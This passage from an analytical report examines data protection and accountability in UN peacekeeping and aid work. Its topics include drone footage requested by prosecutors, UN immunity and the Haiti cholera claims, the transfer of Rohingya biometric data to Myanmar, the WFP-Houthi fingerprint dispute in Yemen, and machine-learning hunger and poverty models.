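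More information may come from an evaluation of digital technology in peacekeeping that OIOS planned to begin in 2026. Because of that plan, OIOS left missions out of its *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026), which covered 41 other entities. However, OIOS does not publish everything. Its *Audit reports* page marks a recent audit of security payments at MONUSCO as "Withheld", and an audit of drone data could easily be withheld too.

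### A prosecutor asks for the film

In a hypothetical case, a UN drone films gunmen burning houses and a woman running from a house with a blue roof. Her face is only a few pixels wide, but any neighbour would recognise her from the house. Two years later, a national prosecutor who has charged one of the gunmen asks the mission for the footage.

The film contains personal data because the woman is identifiable. The mission's mandate to protect civilians was a sufficient basis for recording it, so nobody had to ask her permission. Keeping it for two years is harder to justify. If the mission set the film aside as evidence of an attack, it had a continuing reason to keep it. If the film simply stayed on a server because nobody had set a deletion date, the mission should probably have erased it, and the prosecutor's letter does not excuse the delay. But erasing it now could destroy the best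 evidence of the crime, so the mission should restrict access while its lawyers decide.

The prosecutor cannot seize the film or compel the mission to hand it over, because UN archives are inviolable, but the mission can choose to cooperate. The administration of justice is a legal basis under the bulletin, but a trial is a different purpose from protecting a village, so the head of mission must specify the new purpose. The mission must then consider whether the prosecutor's office will protect the film as well as the UN would. If the film is an intelligence product, the UN's 2022 guidelines on sharing also apply.

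An impact assessment should examine who in the court will see the woman, whether the gunman's friends are still in the district, and whether he could face the death penalty, which the UN opposes. The mission could blur the woman and the roof, send a shorter clip that leaves out the house, or send an analyst's written statement of what the film shows. Editing protects her but makes the evidence easier to challenge, since the defence may reasonably ask what the UN removed.

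This conflict disrupted a trial in June 2008, when the International Criminal Court halted its case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. The prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents, most of them from the UN, on condition of confidentiality, and could not show them to the defence although some might have helped it. The case resumed months later, after the UN and other providers relaxed their conditions. Strict conditions on the film may therefore protect a witness but cause the trial to collapse, so a mission should agree with the prosecutor beforehand on what the defence will see.

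Ideally, the woman should hear about the transfer before it happens, and she might gladly agree to it if she wants the gunman convicted. Under the bulletin, stewards should give people general information, preferably when they collect or transfer the data, unless this would defeat the purpose or breach confidentiality. In practice, she is unlikely to learn that the film exists. The United Nations' *Data Protection and Privacy Notice* is for visitors to its websites, so many people filmed by drones will never see it. If she did apply, the head of mission could refuse solely because the data served judicial cooperation.

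The prosecutor might also write to the government whose soldiers flew the drone. If the soldiers took a copy of the drone's data home, that government could hand it over under its own law, without any of the UN's assessments.

### Where the woman could take a claim

Suppose the mission sends the unedited film, the gunman's friends see it, and they burn down the woman's shop. She cannot sue the mission in a local court. UN officials have immunity for their official acts, though the Secretary-General has a duty to waive that immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.

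The 1946 treaty that grants this immunity also requires the UN, in section 29, to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes of a private law character, meaning claims of the kind one private party might bring against another. The model status-of-forces agreement provides for a standing claims commission in each host country, with one member from the UN, one from the government and a jointly chosen chair, but the UN and its host States have never set one up.

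Missions instead have claims review boards made up of their own staff, which mostly deal with road accidents and property damage. Under General Assembly resolution 52/247 of 1998, they compensate economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not pain or fear, and pay at most $50,000 for an injury or a death. Claimants normally have six months from the harm or its discovery to file, and the claims process generally closes a year after the mission's mandate ends. In Mali that deadline fell in mid-2024, although the UN may keep the mission's records for decades.

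A board can assess the loss of the shop. The woman would find it harder to prove her case, since a board will want evidence that the film, and not a neighbour's gossip, led the men to her. That evidence is in the mission's register of what it sent and to whom. The UNMISS case system that auditors criticised covered accidents and thefts, but it shows the risk of relying on such records. Of its concluded incident cases, 543 had no date for a final report. A claim can also stall for lack of follow-up, as one did after the drone crash on farmland near Goma.

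The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) can investigate an official who leaks film and recommend discipline, but it does not pay victims. If a soldier leaks the film, his own country has jurisdiction. In 2025 OIOS used DNA tests to confirm that two peacekeepers had fathered children in exploitative relationships, and the UN sent the findings to their countries' diplomatic missions in New York. OIOS's annual report does not give the outcome of either case. A case against a soldier over leaked film would be referred in the same way, but with weaker evidence than a DNA test.

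Under the UN's standard agreement with troop contributors, the UN handles claims by outsiders against contingents, but the contributing government is liable if its personnel acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Victims have occasionally won in a contributor's courts. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three Bosnian Muslim men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent off their compound at Srebrenica in 1995. In 2019 it held the State liable for 10 per cent of the damage in the deaths of about 350 others. Both rulings depended on the Dutch government's control over what its soldiers did. If the woman's film leaked from a server in a contributor's capital, she might therefore have a better case against that government than against the UN, provided she could find and pay a lawyer there.

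### The Haiti cholera cases

Haiti is the hardest test of how outside claims fare, because the victims were numerous, well represented and had strong scientific evidence. In October 2010 cholera broke out downstream from a UN camp whose soldiers had recently arrived from Nepal, where the disease was present. Haiti had no recorded cholera in the previous century. Scientists matched the strain to Nepal's, and investigators found that the camp's sewage could easily have entered the river. About 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill.

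In November 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN mission on behalf of 5,000 victims. They asked for at least $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each survivor, as well as clean water and a public apology. In February 2013 the UN replied that it could not receive the claims under section 29, because considering them would involve "a review of political and policy matters". It did not explain why sewage disposal was a policy matter. The mission's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but none existed, so the victims could not ask one to overrule the UN.

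They sued in a federal court in New York that October. The United States government, which owes the UN immunity as its host country, asked the court to dismiss the case. The victims argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide the settlement procedure that the treaty required. The court rejected this argument in January 2015, and an appeals court agreed in August 2016. They held that the UN keeps its immunity even if it breaches its duty to settle claims. A second group argued that the UN had waived its immunity by accepting liability for harm in peacekeeping. That group also lost, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear its case in 2019.

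Public criticism achieved more than the lawsuits. In 2016 Philip Alston, the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". That December Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians, saying that the UN "simply did not do enough", and proposed a $400 million plan to fight cholera and support victims. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and several years later its fund had raised only about 5 per cent of the target. The support went to community projects rather than to individual payments.

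Someone harmed by a data leak would start from a weaker position than the cholera victims. Laboratories can compare cholera strains to help trace an outbreak, but attackers seldom explain how they found an address, so a victim would struggle to show that the leak led to the attack. The UN could also more plausibly describe its decisions about surveillance as "political and policy matters" than its decisions about sanitation.

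### Should the UN keep its immunity?

The strongest argument for immunity is that a hostile government's courts could abuse lawsuits against the UN. Mali opened an espionage inquiry into the investigators of the Moura killings. Without immunity, a Malian judge could have cited data protection to order the UN to identify their witnesses. A mission with data in ten countries' files would also face ten sets of rules, and a contributor might withdraw its troops if any local court could try their commander. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted similar reasoning when it rejected a complaint from relatives of the Srebrenica victims, holding that letting national courts judge operations under a Security Council mandate would let individual States interfere with them.

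Cost is another concern. If the UN had paid every Haitian victim what the lawyers asked for their clients, the bill would have been about $41 billion, more than five years of peacekeeping budgets at the time. Governments that expected such bills might stop sending missions to the places that most need them.

Critics answer that the drafters of the 1946 treaty paired immunity with a duty to settle claims, and that the UN has kept the immunity while neglecting the duty. It is also awkward for an organisation that teaches governments about the rule of law to be the final judge of complaints against itself. Peacekeepers who know that nobody outside the UN can hold them to account have less reason to delete a film on time. The UN's internal discipline helps, but it punishes the employee without compensating the victim.

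The arguments for immunity from lawsuits in the host State's courts are convincing, but they do not justify the UN's failure to offer an independent hearing. The cost argument is much weaker for data than for cholera, since most complainants would seek a correction, a deletion or help for one endangered family.

Interpol, the international police organisation, has immunities of its own, but people whom a government has listed as wanted can apply to an independent commission, whose decisions on correcting or deleting files bind Interpol. The UN tried a weaker model in Kosovo, which it administered after the 1999 war. From 2007 a panel of outside lawyers heard human rights complaints against the UN mission, but it could only give advice. The panel recommended compensation for Roma families whom the UN had housed in camps polluted with lead, and the UN instead offered a voluntary fund for community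 projects. The data protection committee can also only give advice, and its members, unlike the panel's, are UN staff.

The Secretary-General could strengthen it without amending the 1946 treaty, because the bulletin already allows a separate instruction on disputes with people who are not staff. The instruction could let outside members order the deletion of a file, give urgent help to someone a leak has endangered, and accept complaints from a community about sensitive non-personal data. It would also need to let a local lawyer or human rights group submit a complaint on someone's behalf, because the people with most to fear from a UN file may be unable to approach the UN without their neighbours noticing.

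## Refugee and aid data: the Rohingya and Yemen cases

Aid agencies deal with the same governments and armed groups as peace operations, but they have no troops and know much more about the people they serve. A drone crew may record a woman without learning who she is, while the agency that feeds her family has her name, home village, children's ages and often her fingerprints. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme (WFP) share the UN's immunity from lawsuits and write their own data rules.

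### Two questions at one desk

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. Myanmar's government denies them citizenship, and in August 2017 an army crackdown drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. More than a million now live in camps there and depend heavily on aid, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026).

Bangladesh wanted the Rohingya refugees to go home. In November 2017 it agreed with Myanmar that Bangladesh would vet them and Myanmar would then check whether they had lived in Rakhine. These checks required details of villages and relatives that Bangladesh's first registration lacked. In January 2018 UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh, and from June 2018 they jointly registered the refugees, taking photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they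 needed for food, health care and other services.

UNHCR says its staff asked each family whether aid organisations in Bangladesh could have the family's data and, as a separate question, whether Bangladesh could pass the data to Myanmar to establish the family's right to return.

The main investigation of the exercise is Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), for which the group interviewed 24 refugees and 20 aid workers, lawyers and other observers between September 2020 and March 2021. All but one of the refugees said staff told them to register for the card and did not mention Myanmar. Three said they heard about a possible link to returns only after giving their data. One of the few who could read English found "yes" ticked beside Myanmar on his receipt, although nobody had asked him. The one refugee an officer did ask said he agreed because he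 needed the card and did not think he could refuse.

Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data, and Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not drawn up the lists, but that the data in those sent from 2019 onward, such as thumbprint images, came from the joint registration. Twenty-one of the 24 refugees were among those Myanmar had accepted. They learned this afterwards and hid in other camps, afraid that Bangladesh would send them back.

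These interviews cannot show how many of the hundreds of thousands of registered refugees had the same experience, especially as most of the 24 people interviewed were on Myanmar's list. But some of the evidence does not depend on their memories. The receipts were only in English. UNHCR's policy required a data protection impact assessment before such a transfer, and the agency acknowledged that it had carried out several risk assessments but not a full impact assessment. In November 2018, while refugees were protesting in the camps, a UNHCR official told the press that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later complained that the quotation was selective.

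### The agency's defence

UNHCR published its *News comment* (2021) on the same day as the Human Rights Watch investigation. The agency said that staff had explained the exercise in the refugees' own languages, asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, and confirmed each family's answer at least twice before taking a signature. It also said that families who refused received the same aid, but the refugees who spoke to Human Rights Watch said they had signed nothing.

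UNHCR told the investigators that the vast majority had agreed to the transfer, but not how many had refused. The number of refusals would be the best available evidence of whether refugees were asked clearly. People were demonstrating in the camps against the transfer, so a clear question should have produced a good many refusals. UNHCR could answer that most refugees at the time hoped to return once it was safe, but hoping to return eventually does not mean they agreed to have their thumbprints sent then.

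The agency's argument about the right to return is stronger. Myanmar describes the Rohingya as Bengalis who settled illegally, and most have no papers to prove otherwise. If Myanmar accepts that a family lived in Rakhine, that could help the family claim its home. By the end of July 2026 Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 names on Bangladesh's list, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). It accepted 308,797 people as former residents, up from the 180,000 that DW reported in April 2025.

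Myanmar said it could not verify 113,507 Rohingya refugees, and it accused 4,241 of involvement in terrorism. The accused had given their details to obtain food and shelter, and they now risk arrest if they go back. The army that drove the refugees out overthrew Myanmar's elected government in 2021, so it now holds the lists.

Nobody returned under the 2018 and 2019 arrangements, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026). UNHCR said in 2021 that it had found no harm from sharing the data, and Bangladesh had not forced anyone on the lists to return. Both points count in the agency's favour, but it cannot get the data back if either government changes its policy.

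### From ration cards to passports

UNHCR's current rules on sharing data with Myanmar are stricter. According to its *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh, neither the agency nor Bangladesh will share a refugee's data with Myanmar unless UNHCR judges conditions suitable for return and the refugee has decided to go. This is close to what Human Rights Watch had recommended. According to the notice, the commitment comes from the 2018 agreement, yet Bangladesh sent the lists while UNHCR considered Myanmar unsafe. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it could not release the agreement without Bangladesh's permission, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bangladesh broke it or whether it made an exception for families recorded as having consented.

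The rules on refusal are harsher. UNHCR's main basis for processing registration data is now its mandate rather than consent, and refugees who object may lose their registration and aid. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reported that 300 to 400 families lost their food rations and cooking fuel after refusing to give fingerprints and iris scans. Many had lived in Bangladesh since the early 1990s. They feared that their data would reach Bangladeshi or Myanmar authorities, and they objected that the new cards did not identify them as Rohingya.

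UNHCR answered that biometrics prevent fraud and keep donors' confidence, and that the families could still use health care and schools. Refugee representatives said clinics had turned people away. The agency also said it "does not share Rohingya refugees' biometric data" with Myanmar, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list*. That may be true of UNHCR itself, but it would not reassure anyone who knew that thumbprint images had reached Myanmar through Bangladesh.

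Bangladesh's own use of the register has also grown. Its Election Commission wanted access to keep refugees off the voter roll, but was still waiting in August 2025, five months after an agreement, according to *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025). UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* explains that, under a new arrangement, seven government bodies will have access through a government database, including the home ministry, the passport office, the Election Commission and the telecommunications regulator. UNHCR says these bodies will see no new categories of data and that refugees will be able to buy SIM cards legally.

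Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Reject UNHCR-Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement, Fear Persecution* quotes a refugee elder who called the data sharing a betrayal: "We gave our biometric data to UNHCR to receive aid and protection." The outlet is not neutral and does not name its speakers, but the fear of persecution has a basis. Bangladesh's border is officially closed, and in 2025 UNHCR recorded 4,808 people affected when the country turned back or returned Rohingya trying to enter. UNHCR intervened 871 times for people at risk of return and secured the release of 183.

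The first well-documented cases of harm from the new link involve Bangladeshis. When a 21-year-old man applied for a passport in July 2026, the passport office matched his fingerprints to the refugee register and turned him away. His father, a Bangladeshi labourer, had sheltered three refugee families in 2017 and registered his own family to get relief. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that officials have about 1,000 applications from people who want their names removed. Some camp leaders and registration staff had taken bribes to enroll them. The matching system worked as designed, but a fingerprint match shows only that the same person has come back, not whether the original record was correct.

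### Food and fingerprints in Yemen

In Yemen, WFP and the Houthi authorities both wanted a register but disagreed about who should control it. The Houthis, an armed movement aligned with Iran, hold the capital, Sana'a, and much of the north. In 2019 they were fighting the internationally recognised government and a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, while WFP fed more than ten million Yemenis a month.

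In December 2018 WFP discovered that a local partner connected to the Houthi authorities was systematically diverting food. WFP pressed the Houthis to let it register recipients by iris, fingerprint or face, as it already did in government-held areas, so that it could check for itself who collected the rations. Houthi leaders asked it to stop the registration in early April 2019, after realising the system bypassed their supervision, according to *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019).

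A senior Houthi leader, Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, said that WFP insisted on controlling the data in violation of Yemeni law. The Houthis wanted the Social Welfare Fund, an agency in Sana'a, to run the registration. They had also suggested giving recipients cards, or replacing food with cash. Al-Houthi pointed out that WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were leading the war against his movement. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, thought WFP's partnership with Palantir, an American data company that works for intelligence services, had added credibility to the Houthis' suspicion that WFP might be a front for spying.

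The Houthis had an obvious interest in keeping WFP from seeing where the food went. But they also had a serious objection to a foreign-funded body holding the fingerprints of millions of Yemenis in wartime, one that a neutral government might have raised too. WFP had an equally serious reason not to let the Houthis run the register, because that would have given an armed movement a searchable list of the people who needed its permission to get food.

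In June 2019 WFP stopped general food distributions in Sana'a city, affecting 850,000 people. According to WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*, the agency continued its nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing women. Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group said in Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* that civilians had been "on the losing end" both before and after the decision.

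WFP and the Houthi authorities signed an agreement on 3 August. WFP would register nine million people in Houthi areas using smartcards and biometrics, and the authorities promised in writing to admit its staff and equipment. WFP announced in *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019) that food distributions in the city would resume after a two-month gap. A Houthi website emphasised "total transparency" in the registration, according to The New Arab's *UN finalises accord with Yemen rebels to resume food aid*. Both sides could present the deal as a victory, but it was not yet clear what the Houthis would be able to see.

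Six months later, registration was still not running in Houthi areas, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not launched in Yemen*. In 2021 PRIO reported that more than 1.6 million people were registered in the government-held south and said the northern authorities had been slow to accept the system. WFP paused general food distribution in the north in December 2023, citing a lack of money and the failure to agree on a smaller programme for the neediest.

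In August 2025 the Houthis detained 38 WFP employees and the agency suspended its work in their territory, according to L'Orient Today's *WFP terminates all staff contracts in Yemen* (2026). In January 2026 WFP decided to end the contracts of all 365 staff there. The Houthis have called detained UN workers spies without offering evidence, and the UN denies the accusation, according to Arab News' *UN food agency shutting down in Houthi-held northern Yemen*. The accusation of spying was already part of the dispute over fingerprints in 2019, though that dispute did not cause all of these events.

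The Houthis have since seized Yemen's Red Sea coast and displaced more than 120,000 people within the country, according to Slodkowski (2026, *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate*). WFP is expanding its work in Taiz, Aden and Lahj, in the south. The 2019 suspension deprived 850,000 people of two months of rations, and WFP did not get the system it had wanted in return. WFP's best defence is that continuing would have meant knowingly supporting fraud, and that donors might have stopped funding everyone's rations.

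The fingerprint system also might not have ended the theft. Fingerprint checks can stop a corrupt partner from inventing recipients or collecting rations in other people's names, but they cannot stop a gunman from taking half the sack outside the distribution point or an official from deciding which families may register.

### When refusing means going hungry

Under UNHCR's guidance, as Human Rights Watch quotes it, consent is free only if people "have a genuine choice" and can refuse without adverse consequences. A refugee in Cox's Bazar who refuses to register cannot easily buy food in place of aid, because Bangladesh restricts refugees' work.

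Even a sincere promise that refusal is safe may not make refugees feel free to refuse. If UNHCR's account is right, a family could have refused to share its data with Myanmar and kept its card. The refugee who was asked did not believe this, and he was answering an official who controlled something his family needed. His doubt was reasonable because officials asked about aid and data sharing on the same day. Human Rights Watch wanted separate exercises for aid and for returns, ideally with separate databases.

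Poor people can consent, and it would be insulting to conclude otherwise. Patients agree to surgery in emergencies, and a hungry person may gladly give a fingerprint to stop someone else from taking their ration. But a patient can ask what the operation involves and usually has a doctor whose interests match their own. In Yemen, an agency and an armed movement negotiated over who would hold recipients' fingerprints, without the recipients taking part.

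Aid agencies can make it easier to refuse, for example by offering a photo card to anyone who does not want to give fingerprints. They can also stop claiming consent and rely on their mandate or on the person's vital interests. Where people have no real choice, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favours this second approach in its *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, now in its third edition. The approach is more honest, but it leaves the agency solely responsible for limiting what it collects and how it uses the data. UNHCR no longer claims consent in its notice, while the number of government bodies that can see the data is growing.

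### Why a fingerprint is not like a name

Some people who flee a war survive by changing their names, but they can't change their fingerprints or irises, and changing a face takes surgery. If a refugee's fingerprints leak, nobody can replace them the way a bank replaces a customer's leaked password.

A biometric system usually stores a template, a set of numbers that software derives from a scan. When the person returns, the software makes a new template and reports a match if the similarity between the two passes a threshold. A template is safer than a picture because it is hard to read without suitable software. But researchers have reconstructed usable fingerprints and faces from templates, and anyone with compatible software can use one to search for the same person in another database. Bangladesh sent Myanmar thumbprint images, from which any system can make its own templates.

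The risk of a false biometric match depends on the task. If software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons (an invented figure), checking a woman against her own card would take one comparison, so a false match would be very unlikely. Searching for her in a register of a million people would take a million comparisons and produce one false match on average. Agencies that want to catch people registering twice therefore collect prints from several fingers, and often scans of both irises, to make errors rarer. Preventing fraud this way requires the largest and most dangerous collection of data. The software can also fail to recognise people whose fingerprints have been worn down by years of manual labour.

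Under its 2019 biometrics policy, the ICRC may store aid recipients' biometric data on a card that the recipient keeps, but not in a central database. A thief cannot use the card, and an army that raids the office finds no biometric register. In return, the ICRC accepted that it would not be able to detect a family that had enrolled twice under different names. The same system might have been a compromise in Yemen, where the Houthis had themselves proposed cards. WFP could have confirmed that the right person was collecting each ration, but not that each person had only one card.

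### The aid sector's rules on data and AI

OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, issued its *Data Responsibility Guidelines* in 2021. They cover both personal data and sensitive non-personal data. Staff in each country should agree on how sensitive each type of data is there, because a list of clinics may be harmless after a flood but dangerous in a war where one side bombs clinics. They should also assess the impact of a data project before it starts, write data-sharing agreements, and record leaks and near misses so that colleagues can learn from them. The main aid organisations adopted similar joint guidance in 2021 and revised it in 2023.

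OCHA's guidelines bind its own staff, while other agencies follow their own policies. UNHCR already required an impact assessment in 2018, so a lack of rules was not the main problem in Bangladesh. A former senior official told Human Rights Watch that staff generally did not carry out these assessments. Careful organisations can also suffer breaches. In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had accessed the data of more than 515,000 people, many of whom it was helping to find missing relatives.

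The ICRC handbook has a chapter on AI, and the ICRC published an AI policy in 2024. The ICRC's advice largely matches the UN system's principles on AI. It asks staff to establish first that a simpler tool would not do. The handbook warns that consent is a weak basis for using AI, because an agency can hardly explain in advance what a model may infer from someone's data. OCHA's data centre published a briefing note on AI the same year and had earlier offered outside reviews of forecasting models. None of these documents lets aid recipients demand that an agency switch a system off.

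### Estimating hunger and choosing who gets cash

Since 2020 WFP has run HungerMap LIVE, a public map of how many people in each region of a country are eating too little. The agency telephones households where it can, as it has done in Yemen, and asks what they have eaten. If it has no recent survey for an area, a machine-learning model estimates the figure from data such as past food consumption, prices, rainfall and conflict deaths.

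Giulia Martini and her colleagues, several of them WFP staff, tested the approach in *Nature Food* in 2022. Their models explained up to 81 per cent of the variation in the share of people with insufficient food. That is a good result for regions nobody can survey, but much of the accuracy may come from distinguishing chronically hungry regions from well-fed ones. A sudden rise in hunger after a port closes is harder to estimate and matters more to an aid agency. The models were also trained mainly on data from accessible places, as are forecasts built on patrol reports. The study was peer-reviewed, but largely the same people built and tested the models.

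The map has a major advantage over a register of recipients because it needs no fingerprints and shows regions instead of families. It is still sensitive, since a government that denies a famine may object to a region marked in red, as some governments object to forecasts of violence.

Choosing individual recipients requires more intrusive data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government and the American charity GiveDirectly used machine learning to decide who should receive emergency cash. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, then trained a model to predict those standards from mobile phone records, such as how often someone called or added credit. The model then estimated which other subscribers were poorest.

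Emily Aiken and her colleagues published an evaluation of Togo's model in *Nature* in 2022. The model wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than choosing whole districts or occupations, which was the government's alternative. It would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35 per cent more than a full household register, which Togo did not have. The researchers had helped design the programme, so this was not an outside audit, but they checked the model against survey answers and published the unfavourable results.

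Using call records to decide who receives cash aid misses people without phones, and those refused have little chance of contesting a decision based on calling patterns. Togo used this method to respond to a pandemic. In a war, the same records would also show who called whom and which side of the front line they were on at the time.
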